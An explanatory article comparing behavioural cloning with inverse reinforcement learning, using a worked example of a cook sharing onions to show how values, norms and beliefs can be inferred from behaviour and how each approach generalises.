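# Inferring the values behind human behaviour, and how it differs from imitating actions

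## What is the difference between copying what people do and learning what they value?

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of someone else using it. Engineers don't have to write out every rule by hand, and the system avoids a long and possibly dangerous period of trial and error. Researchers differ over what the system should learn from the records. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the most intuitive approach as working out how an expert performs a task and reproducing the behaviour. The alternative is to look for the aim that would explain the expert's behaviour.

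A system that copies what a person does and one that learns what the person values can both behave just like that person while circumstances stay the same. They differ in what they have learned from training, and so in what they do when circumstances change.

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. One works beside the onion store, while the other has to walk around the counter to reach it. The first cook picks up an onion and hands it to her slower neighbour instead of dropping it into her own pot, losing a few seconds of cooking time. (In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) built an experiment on a video game with much the same layout.) A camera records many evenings of this, and a machine has to learn from the recording.

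### Copying the action

The recording is a set of demonstrations, each a sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. It includes where both cooks stood, who held what, how full the pots were, and what the first cook did next. From these demonstrations the machine can learn a policy, which is a rule for which action, or mix of actions, an agent takes in each situation. For example, one line of a policy could be "When the neighbour walks past empty-handed, hand him the onion three times out of ten."

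Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the procedure. The engineer collects demonstrations, then chooses a form for the policy, such as a neural network, and a loss function that measures how far the policy's actions are from the person's. An optimiser then adjusts the network to make that loss small. If the person passes an onion to help a neighbour make soup, the policy learns to pass an onion in that situation, but nothing in the procedure refers to soup, sharing or the neighbour's welfare.

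How far a cloned policy generalises beyond its demonstrations depends on the network and the data. It can cope with new situations that share the structure of the old ones. But its small errors lead it into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered, where it makes larger errors. Gammelli and colleagues count this problem among the main obstacles to trusting such policies. It is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use.

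### Inferring what would explain the action

The other approach needs a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number for how much the agent is assumed to want it. A reward function for the kitchen might give ten points for a delivered soup, subtract one for every second lost, and add points when the neighbour has an onion. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour, meaning that the person does as well as anyone could by their own reward function. Once a system has a reward function, it can use ordinary planning or reinforcement learning to find actions that score well on it, including actions the person never took.

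Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot clones the expert's actions, it learns to turn right at a particular intersection and can fail at intersections the expert never visited. With IRL, the robot could learn that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and then look for such roads in other parts of the city.

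Copying also goes wrong when the learner wants different things from the person it watches. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, tested this on people. Their 43 participants watched two other players choose among slot machines that paid out in food. They knew which foods each player liked, but never saw what the machines paid out. Only one of the players shared their tastes. On a third of the trials, the participants chose a machine themselves, knowing they might have to eat the food it paid out. Copying would have led them to good choices after watching the player with similar tastes, but to bad ones after watching the other. They picked the best machine for themselves about equally often in both cases, though they picked the worst one more often after watching the player with different tastes. A model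 of inference fitted almost every participant's choices better than a model of imitation did, even after the researchers let the imitation model flip its preferences for the dissimilar player.

In that experiment, people knew the preferences and inferred the facts about the machines. The kitchen example is the reverse, because everyone can see what an onion does for a soup but has to infer what the cook wants.

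### Three explanations for one onion

Suppose that passing the onion costs the cook 4 seconds and saves her neighbour 10. (The numbers are invented.) At least three reward functions would explain why she does it:

- She cares how he fares, and counts a second of his time as worth half a second of her own. Passing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 to her.
- She follows a local rule that whoever stands nearest the onions shares them, and keeping to the rule is worth 5 seconds to her. Passing is worth 5 − 4 = 1.
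- She expects a favour back, and thinks there is an even chance that he will save her 10 seconds some other evening. Passing is worth 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1.

Keeping the onion is worth 0 in each account, so all three predict that she passes it, and by the same margin. More recordings of the same scene would not favour one account over another. All three are standard explanations of why people give. *Altruism and the pressure to share*, a laboratory study in Tanzania, lists the same reasons for sharing: people expect to meet again, their own wellbeing depends partly on another person's, or they follow a social norm.

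The accounts come apart only when the situation changes. With the same invented numbers, and a return favour that stays the same size, they predict the following:

| Change in the kitchen | She cares about him | She follows the rule | She expects a favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| He leaves for good tonight | Passes | Passes | Keeps |
| Nobody can tell who left the onion | Passes | Depends on why she follows the rule | Keeps |
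| Passing costs 8 seconds and still saves him 10 | Keeps | Keeps, unless the rule is absolute for her | Keeps |
| Passing costs 8 seconds but saves him 30 | Passes | Keeps, unless the rule is absolute for her | Keeps |
| He already has all the onions he can use | Keeps | Passes | Probably keeps |

Increasing only the time that passing takes reveals little about what a cook values. At 8 seconds, all three sums fall to −3, and only a cook who treats the rule as a duty, however long it takes, keeps passing. Varying the time is more informative when the benefit to the neighbour varies too.

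The cloned policy has no column in the table because it does not model why she passes onions. If its inputs do not show that the neighbour is leaving, it will keep passing him onions, since the counter looks the same as before. If they do show it, what the policy does depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

### How well the tests work on people

Experimenters have used changes of this kind to try to separate people's motives. *Know your neighbor*, a study of fairness among people who know each other, describes an earlier experiment by Leider and colleagues with Harvard undergraduates from the same dormitory. The students played dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say. The researchers varied who received the money and whether the recipient would learn who had sent it. This let them separate generosity to a random stranger from generosity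 to a friend, and both from generosity motivated by the prospect of future dealings. Many other experiments instead make every encounter anonymous and unrepeated. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* did so to keep concern for reputation low, and then left reputation out of its model of why people act.

Such settings probably do not remove the motive entirely. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* reports that people give less when the cues of real privacy are stronger, so a promise of anonymity may leave some sense of an audience. It also reports the view that people give in one-off encounters because of psychological mechanisms that guard against alienating a useful partner. If that is right, a cook who gives an onion to a departing neighbour may be acting from a habit of treating everyone as someone she will meet again, so the gift does not show that she cares about him.

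Reciprocity is also hard to classify. Some people return a kindness even in an anonymous game where they won't interact again. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* distinguishes this "strong reciprocity" from the "weak" kind, in which people return a kindness because they expect a reward. A cook who passes the onion because her neighbour helped her last week doesn't fit exactly into any of the three columns.

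The largest test was of the uncertain cell in the table, the rule-follower without an audience. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, ran four series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Each started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green, but nobody enforced it and breaking it harmed no one. Even so, 70% waited. The share was 58% among participants who first had to answer questions showing they understood what waiting would cost them. On average, participants gave up about half of their possible earnings.

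So people still often follow rules when there is no audience, victim or penalty. In the kitchen, a cook who shares onions in secret might be kind or obedient. It would help to see what he does when the other cook already has onions to spare, because the rule still requires him to pass them even though the other cook doesn't need them.

### Norms, values and moral codes

The sharing rule is a norm, a shared rule about what people should or should not do, which can guide action independently of what anyone wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to follow a norm on the condition that they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. A common habit need not depend on these conditions. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they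 would do so whatever they expected of others.

A norm can also shape behaviour without anyone visibly obeying it. The same entry cites an anthropologist's report on the Ik, hunter-gatherers who were starving at the time. They hunted alone so that nobody would be there to claim a share of the catch. A system that cloned their behaviour would learn to hunt alone without learning about the duty to share, which explains why they did it.

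Values are broader than norms. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, describes them as desirable goals that reach across particular actions and situations, whereas norms usually concern specific ones. People rank their values by importance, and the ranking matters because almost any act bears on several at once. Handing over the onion serves what Schwartz calls benevolence at some expense to achievement. A value system is the relative importance a person or group gives to different values, which guides choices across many situations. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a set of weights. An option's worth to a person is then a sum such as

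worth = w₁ × benevolence + w₂ × achievement,

where w₁ and w₂ describe the person, and the scores for benevolence and achievement describe the option.

A moral code is the set of values and norms by which a group judges conduct right or wrong. This is morality in the descriptive sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains as the codes of conduct that a society or group puts forward. One can describe such a code without endorsing it. If the kitchen staff think a cook who hoards onions has done something wrong, and would think the same of one who hoards the good knives, they have the beginnings of a moral code.

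### Action, task goal and value system

Discussions of learning from people often fail to distinguish between actions, goals and values. When a cook passes an onion to her neighbour, the action is the pass itself, which a camera can record. Her goal is what she is trying to achieve in this kitchen, perhaps to make plenty of soup without letting her neighbour fall too far behind. Her value system is the weight she gives to other people's welfare against her own success, and it should also affect how she divides the holiday shifts and whether she reports a colleague's mistake.

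A reward function could in principle express any of this. In practice, its terms usually refer to features of a single task, such as onions, pots and seconds, so it gives no guidance about holiday shifts. The founding work on IRL explicitly focused on tasks. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used driving as an example and presented their algorithm as a way of "learning the task demonstrated by the expert". They guaranteed performance close to the expert's, but acknowledged that the algorithm might not recover the expert's reward function. Such an algorithm can make a car drive well without revealing much about what the driver cares about.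 This pattern has lasted. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that the rewards that systems learn from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular human values.

There is no sharp line between a task goal and a value system. If a system infers from the cook's behaviour in the kitchen that she gives weight to her neighbour's time, it has found something that could be part of her value system, but it still lacks evidence that her neighbour's time matters as much in her other choices. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) addressed this gap in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, writing that they knew of no AI research on uncovering the value systems behind human behaviour, although there had been plenty on mimicking human actions, including IRL.

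The distinction matters most when an AI system faces a situation nobody demonstrated, because it has no action to copy and the goal of an earlier task may not apply. An inferred value can still guide the system, but can mislead it if the inference was wrong. A system that watched the cook share onions and wrongly inferred that she does it to earn favours would share them as she does, but not with someone who could never return the favour.

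## How can a machine work out values from behaviour?

To infer a person's values from their behaviour, a machine needs a forward model, which is a theory of how someone with given values would act. It then works backwards from the recorded actions, looking for the values that would have made them likely.

### From values to choices

Suppose the cook passes onions only out of concern for her neighbour. Passing one costs her c and gives him a benefit b, and she puts weight w on his benefit. Passing is therefore worth wb − c to her, and keeping the onion is worth 0. If she were perfectly rational, she would pass whenever wb − c was above zero and never when it was below. Real people are less consistent, so researchers commonly use a softer rule:

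chance of sharing = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wb − c)))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. When sharing and keeping are worth the same to the cook, she does each half the time. The more sharing is worth to her, the closer the chance that she shares gets to 1.

This "noisily rational" rule assumes that people make mistakes at random, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. It treats each choice as independent of the last, so it can't account for the cook keeping an onion because she has just given one away. It also assumes that the machine's estimates of b and c match hers.

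*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of the rule, known as Boltzmann rationality. It multiplies the worth of each option by a coefficient for how consistently the person picks the better one. The formula above sets this coefficient to 1. The paper also mentions other models of the person, including one in which the person acts rationally apart from occasional lapses. The machine can use any of these models in the same procedure, but its conclusions about the person's values may depend on which it uses.

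### From choices back to values

Let b = 1 and c = 1, and suppose the machine considers only two possibilities. Either the cook counts her neighbour's benefit at half her own (w = 0.5) or she counts it at twice her own (w = 2). Before watching her, the machine gives each possibility a probability of one half, which is its prior. It then sees her share three times out of four.

| | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
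|---|---|---|
| Worth of sharing, wb − c | −0.5 | 1 |
| Chance of sharing | 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)) = 0.3775 | 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.7311 |
| Chance of keeping | 0.6225 | 0.2689 |
| Chance of three shares and one refusal | 0.3775³ × 0.6225 = 0.0335 | 0.7311³ × 0.2689 = 0.1051 |

The last row gives the likelihood, the chance of the observed behaviour under each possibility. (The refusal could have come first, second, third or last, but that multiplies both figures by four and makes no difference.) Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by its prior and divides by the total:

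probability that w = 2 = (0.5 × 0.1051) / (0.5 × 0.1051 + 0.5 × 0.0335) ≈ 0.76

This is the posterior, the machine's probability after seeing the evidence. The choice rule needs noise because neither value of w could explain what she did without it. A perfectly rational cook with w = 2 would have shared all four times, and one with w = 0.5 would never have shared.

The answer also depends on the machine's starting assumptions. If it had given w = 2 a prior of one in five, the posterior would be about 0.44. If it had started with equal priors but assumed that she chooses almost at random, with a consistency coefficient of 0.1, the posterior would be about 0.54, because a very erratic person's choices reveal little about her values.

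More data would make the machine more confident. After 30 shares in 40 choices, the posterior for w = 2 is above 0.9999. But the machine has compared only two strengths of concern for the neighbour, so the same choices would give the same posterior even if the cook were really following the sharing rule.

### When one action leads to another

Most behaviour is a series of actions, and an early one often makes sense only because of what it leads to. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process. As Sun and van der Schaar (2025) set out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, it consists of:

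- the possible states, or situations;
- the available actions;
- the transition dynamics, which give the chance that an action in one state leads to each other state;
- a reward function;
- the probabilities of starting in each state;
- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

In IRL, the reward function is the missing item.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a head chef's job in terms of states and actions. The state includes the staff, ingredients and free burners, and the actions include giving people tasks. Sending someone for two eggs helps with both a frittata and a soufflé, so an observer can't yet tell which the chef is making. Later actions may make it clear.

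For a series of actions, the choice rule replaces the immediate worth of an action with its Q-value. This is the total reward the person can expect if they take the action now and act as well as possible afterwards. The chance of taking action a in state s becomes

exp(αQ(s, a)) / the sum of exp(αQ(s, a′)) over every available action a′,

where α is the consistency coefficient. With two actions worth wb − c and 0, and α = 1, this is the onion rule again.

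Ramachandran and Amir introduced Bayesian IRL in 2007. It works like the onion calculation, except that the candidates are whole reward functions, and the result is a probability distribution over them. It is computationally demanding because the machine has to work out the best plan under each candidate before it can calculate how likely the recorded actions were. Bajgar and colleagues note that it may need to do this thousands of times. Their method proposes Q-values first and works back to the rewards, which takes much less computation. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted Q-value expected at the next step.

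### Three ways to choose a reward function

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* first characterised every reward function under which a known policy would be optimal. This original formulation of IRL did not use probabilities over rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. Whatever the cook does next, she receives the same reward for her current state, so that reward doesn't affect the comparison between actions. The states her chosen action leads to must therefore be worth at least as much to her, on average, as those any other action leads to.

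Each rejected action in each state gives one such inequality, with the rewards as the unknowns. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them all, because any behaviour is then optimal. To avoid this, Ng and Russell looked for rewards that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by as much as possible. Multiplying every reward by ten would make that gap ten times larger, so the method caps the size of the rewards (Brown University lecture, 2024). It can also penalise rewards in many states, which favours simpler explanations. The resulting problem is a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve efficiently. The paper also had a version for recorded trajectories, where the full policy is unknown. The Brown lecture describes the algorithm proposed for an unknown environment as impractical but an important first step.

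Abbeel and Ng changed the aim in 2004. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of a situation such as soups delivered or onions passed. Adding up each feature over time, with later amounts discounted, and averaging over many runs gives a policy's feature expectations. The expected reward of a policy is then simply

weights × feature expectations.

Suppose the cook averages 12 soups and 8 passed onions an evening, ignoring discounting. A machine with the same averages earns the same reward, whether she cares more about soups, more about onions, or equally about both. It can therefore match her performance without knowing her weights. Gammelli and colleagues show that if the feature expectations differ by at most ε and the weight vector has length at most 1, the rewards also differ by at most ε.

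The algorithm builds a collection of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the person's behaviour outscores every policy in the collection by the widest margin. If that margin is tiny, it stops. Otherwise, it computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and starts another round.

Many different policies, or mixtures of them, can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one. Among all the ways of spreading probability over possible paths that match the person's feature totals, they choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that favours particular paths no more than the match requires. Where actions have certain outcomes, this gives

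chance of a path = exp(reward of the path) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, so that the chances add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and a path's chance rises exponentially with its reward.

### The maximum-entropy loop

The machine finds the feature weights by repeating four steps:

1. It starts with a guess at the weights, which gives every state a reward.
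2. It works backwards from the end of the task to find how likely the person would be to take each action if that guess were right.
3. It works forwards from the starting state to find how often such a person would visit each state.
4. It compares the features of those expected visits with the features in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature that the person encountered more often than expected, lowers the weight of any they encountered less often, and returns to step 2.

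The number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the task, but the backward and forward passes let the machine avoid listing them all.

The onion choice gives a simple example of this loop. Suppose the only feature is whether the neighbour gets an onion, with weight θ. The cook gave him one 75% of the time. The machine starts with θ = 0, which gives a prediction of 50%. The gap between the observed and predicted rates is 0.25, so the machine adds 0.25 to θ, and the prediction rises to 56%. The gap is now 0.19, so the next step raises θ to 0.44 and the prediction to 61%. θ settles at 1.10, where the prediction is 75%. If the machine is given that b and c are both 1, then θ = w − 1, so its estimate of w is 2.1. This method gives a single best estimate of w, whereas the earlier calculation gave probabilities for two possible values.

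For longer tasks, it matters whether the probabilities apply to whole paths or to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two places. Their model assigns probabilities to whole paths, so each route gets a one-third chance. The action-by-action rule gives one route 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two start with the same action and share its probability. A machine using that rule would predict that half of drivers take the first route. If only a third did, it would wrongly infer that drivers dislike that route. The whole-path model could make the opposite mistake if people actually decide one junction at a time.

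Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They treated the road network as a Markov decision process with over 300,000 states, one for each stretch of road. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they gave the model the start and destination of the other 7,403 and compared its most likely route with the one the driver took. The two routes shared 79% of their distance on average. Choosing the fastest route by expected travel time gave 72%, and the action-by-action rule gave 77%, or 78% when the researchers used its learned penalties to find the route with the lowest total. Inferring preferences helped to predict routes, but most of the gain over the fastest route did not depend on maximum entropy. The experiment tested only predictions, so it can't show whether the weights match what the drivers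 care about.

The 2008 method relied on an approximation for environments where chance affects outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, lets each action depend only on what has happened so far, not on future chance events. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) described it as the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

### What cloning computes instead

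Behavioural cloning uses the same demonstrations for a simpler calculation. In the form that Sun and van der Schaar give, it finds the policy π that maximises

the average of log π(a | s) over the demonstrations,

where π(a | s) is the chance that the policy takes action a in state s. The logarithm is largest when the policy gives high probability to whatever the person did. In the onion example, the best possible policy shares with probability 0.75. Maximum-entropy IRL also predicts 75%, but it gets there through a weight on an outcome, while cloning stores only the probability of the action.

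Behavioural cloning doesn't need a model of what actions lead to, so it can take little computation. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes ALVINN, a 1988 system that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. Its network had a single hidden layer of five units, and the system drove across North America.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires more than imitation does. To work out the plan that a reward function would produce, a machine needs to know how actions change the environment, or at least be able to try them out, perhaps in a simulator. Bajgar and colleagues say that IRL can generalise better than imitation but generally takes more computation.

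| Method | Needs, besides demonstrations | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | A form for the policy, such as a neural network | A policy |
| Feature matching | Features, and a model of the environment or access to it | A policy that does about as well as the person, and weights that may not be theirs |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Features, and a model of the environment or access to it | A single set of weights, and a probability for each path |
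| Bayesian IRL | A prior over reward functions, and usually a model of the environment or access to it | A probability distribution over reward functions |

Some versions of IRL work from recordings alone. They estimate the effects of actions from the transitions in the data, so they have little evidence about actions that nobody took.

### Inferring what the person believes

All these calculations assume that the person sees the situation as the machine does. Suppose the cook keeps her onion four times in a row. If the machine assumes she knows her neighbour has run out (b = 1), then with equal priors it assigns a probability of 0.97 to w = 0.5 and concludes that she cares little about him.

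But perhaps she thinks he has plenty. Then she expects an onion to bring him no benefit, and wb is zero whatever her w is. Her chance of keeping the onion is 0.73 either way, so the machine can't learn how much she cares from four refusals. Because it didn't account for her mistake about the facts, it is confidently wrong about her values, and watching more refusals would make it more confident.

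Inverse planning offers a way to avoid this. It infers the mental states behind an action by applying Bayes' rule to a model of planning. When it covers beliefs as well as desires, it scores them in pairs:

probability of a belief and a desire, given the actions ∝ chance of the actions, given both × prior probability of both

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) In the kitchen example, suppose the machine starts with even odds that the cook knows her neighbour has run out, however much she cares about him. After four refusals, it assigns a probability of only 0.60 to w = 0.5, and 0.79 to the cook thinking he has enough. It could learn more by checking whether she can see his counter.

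Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out a framework of this kind in 2009, but their models inferred only goals and assumed that the agent knew its whole environment. The researchers showed people animated figures moving through simple mazes and asked them to judge where the figures were heading. The models assumed that each figure would take a roughly efficient route to its goal, with some noise, and they predicted people's judgements well. This is evidence about how people interpret behaviour in simple settings.

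*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), by the same researchers, models how an agent's beliefs and desires can be inferred together. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017), by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, extends this to what the agent has perceived. Neuroscientists are also interested in the assumptions behind an animal's behaviour. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) presents a method for inferring an agent's internal model of its task, and demonstrates it on simulated agents catching fireflies in virtual reality.

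In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) applied inverse planning to something closer to values. They studied a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, they share it; if one steals, the thief takes everything; and if both steal, neither gets anything. A player who cares only about money never does worse by stealing, yet real contestants split about half the time. The model therefore gives players weights on equity and reputation as well as money, and infers these weights together with the player's beliefs from a single choice. It includes beliefs because a player who steals might be greedy, or might value fairness but expect the other player to steal.

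The researchers compared the model's inferences with those of people who read about the same games, and found that the model captured how these readers attributed motives to the players. They did not test whether the model or the readers were right about the players, so the results support inverse planning as an account of how people infer values, but don't show that it is a reliable way to find out what someone values.

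### Who chooses the features

In most of these methods, the machine infers how much weight to give each feature, but a person has already chosen the features. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel, maintenance and other factors. But the features they gave the model described the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between roads. A driver's concern for safety could affect the weights only through those features, perhaps as a preference for a certain type of road. The researchers also chose to fit one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so the model could not show how their preferences differed.

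Leaving out a feature can make the machine infer the opposite of what a person values. Suppose the designer of the kitchen system records the cook's effort but not her neighbour's benefit. She still makes the effort three times out of four, so the machine can fit her behaviour only by giving effort a positive weight of 1.10. This weight implies that she enjoys walking over with onions. The machine would then predict that she prefers handing them over one at a time to carrying several at once.

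Inverse planning involves the same kind of choice, since someone has to specify beforehand the possible goals or motives and how likely each one is. The split-or-steal model has no term for keeping promises, so if a player split the money because she had promised to, the model would have to attribute her choice to a concern for equity or reputation.

Designers can avoid naming features by training a neural network to produce the reward directly from raw data. They still choose that data, and if it contains nothing about the neighbour, the network can't learn that the cook cares about him. If it does, the network may learn a reward that predicts her behaviour well, but nothing in the reward will be labelled as kindness or fairness.

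## Does a model of values generalise better than a copied policy?

The main argument for inferring values is that a person's values stay the same when circumstances change, so a model of them should still predict what the person does. Suppose that passing an onion costs the cook c = 2, and that she passes one 20% of the time. Under the noisily rational choice rule, this means that

wb − c = ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ −1.39,

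so wb, what her neighbour's benefit is worth to her, is about 0.61. Then someone moves the onion store closer, and the cost falls to 0.5. The value model now predicts that she will share with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(0.61 − 0.5))) ≈ 0.53.

A cloned policy that has only ever seen her at the old cost still predicts 20%.

The figure of 53% also depends on the assumption that the cook's consistency coefficient, which sets how strongly a change in cost affects her choices, is 1. The same recording gives a prediction of 35% with a coefficient of 0.5 and 83% with a coefficient of 2. The lower coefficient also makes wb negative, at about −0.77, so the machine would infer that she prefers her neighbour to go without. If she instead follows a fixed rule of sharing one onion in five, the clone's prediction is correct.

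Recording her at two different costs would let the machine estimate the coefficient, but it would also help the clone. If the clone has the cost among its inputs and is a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no choices, it fits the same curve as the value model and makes the same prediction at the new cost. For a single choice like this one, the value model has no advantage over a clone with the right inputs, the right form and varied demonstrations.

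The value model is more useful when the change creates new options. If someone installs a chute that carries onions to the neighbour's counter with almost no effort, the clone has no examples of anyone using it. A machine with a model of what the chute does and how much the cook values the neighbour's benefit can predict that she will probably use it.

### How a clone's errors build up

Cloning can fail even if the kitchen stays the same, because small errors build up. A cook who drops an onion picks it up, but a clone trained on evenings when nobody dropped one has no example of this to copy. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed how much damage such errors can do. In the worst case, the loss grows with the square of the task's length, or horizon. Suppose that a clone makes a mistake on 1% of steps in familiar situations, and that an evening has 100 steps. If it recovers from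 every mistake immediately, it spends an average of one step per evening in trouble. If its first mistake leads to a situation the demonstrations didn't cover, and it never recovers, the average is about 37 steps.

In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The clone attempts the task, and a person says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The engineer adds these answers to the demonstrations and retrains the clone. This teaches the clone to recover from its mistakes, but someone must be available to keep correcting it.

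A clone can also learn the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A clone that can see the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone may fail to brake for a pedestrian. Giving a clone more information can therefore make it drive worse. Inferring a reward doesn't rule out this kind of mistake. If the neighbour always thanks the cook for an onion, a machine might infer that the cook wants to be thanked.

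*Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) argues for a similar reason that self-driving cars need to model what people want. Children walking to school along a pavement may see an ice cream van and run across the road. A system that extrapolates from their past movement will not predict this, whereas one that models what children want might. But a system that only matches patterns could also learn to slow down near ice cream vans, if enough of them appeared in its training data.

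### The case that cloning is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the pessimistic view of cloning by showing that the number of demonstrations a clone needs does not have to grow with the length of the task. Their result assumes that the total reward stays within a fixed range and that the policy gets no harder to learn as the task gets longer.

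The earlier analysis takes the error rate per step as given, but we can instead count the evenings on which the clone errs. Suppose the clone has seen enough recordings that it departs from the cook's behaviour on only one evening in 100. Even if every departure ruins the evening, the clone loses on average at most 1% of the reward at stake, however many steps an evening has. A longer evening also provides more examples of the same policy. This is a good defence of cloning in the kitchen where the cook made the recordings, but it guarantees nothing in a kitchen with different costs or a new chute.

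Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had already shown that the two approaches are closely related. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), they showed that inferring a reward function and then finding the best policy for it produces a policy that matches the person's occupancy measure, which is how often the person reaches each situation and takes each action there. Their method matches this measure more directly. One network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the person's, and the policy learns to produce behaviour that this network can't distinguish from the person's. Sun and van der Schaar likewise describe imitation and IRL as two ways of matching a distribution of behaviour.

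Comparisons between cloning and IRL are hard to interpret because most IRL methods let the policy practise in the environment, or in a model of it. The policy therefore encounters the consequences of its own mistakes during training, which a plain clone never does. If the IRL system performs better in the same environment, the practice may explain the difference.

For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) recorded 610,608 episodes in which one person gave another an instruction or a question in a virtual playroom, such as a request to lift an object. They then trained agents to imitate both roles. Agents that also trained by interacting, with rewards derived from ideas in IRL, behaved better than agents that only learned to copy actions, and some of their abilities extended beyond the recorded situations. This result supports interactive training,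 but it doesn't show that the agents had learned why people wanted the objects lifted.

### Taking a reward somewhere new

Changing the environment is a better test of whether a machine has learned something useful. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, still list changes of task, surroundings and body among the main challenges for robots. A movement that works for one robot arm may be impossible for another. A reward for a clean cup applies to both arms, and Gammelli and colleagues suggest that learned rewards could carry over between robots that do similar work.

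Both approaches have succeeded in practice. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that used expert demonstrations to learn a cost function for placing its feet, which let its planning generalise to different terrains. They also describe a surgical robot that learned a direct mapping from situations to movements. Its designers got it to generalise without a reward function by recording demonstrations in a variety of situations.

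A learned reward transfers well only if it is the right one. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and they can recommend different actions in a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods by how they deal with this:

- Some methods pick any reward that fits and plan with it. This works if the choice happens to be right, but empirical studies have found that it often fails.
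- Others choose the policy that would do least badly under the most unfavourable reward that fits. This can be too cautious, and the policy can be hard to compute.
- A third group averages over the rewards that fit, giving each a weight.

For example, the three predictions for the cheaper onion were 35%, 53% and 83%. The first approach would use only one of them, perhaps the worst, while the third would take all three into account.

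Lazzati and Metelli favour averaging, but note that the weights are difficult to choose. Giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits in effect makes the machine start out expecting some kinds of behaviour more than others, because some policies are optimal under far more of these rewards. Their method corrects for this and then plans with the average of the rewards that fit, for which they derive a formula. Their numerical simulations illustrate how the method's behaviour relates to the expert's, but this is much weaker evidence than a broad benchmark against cloning would be. Their theory also shows why planning with the average reward can't guarantee success, since that reward may still differ from the one the person acts on.

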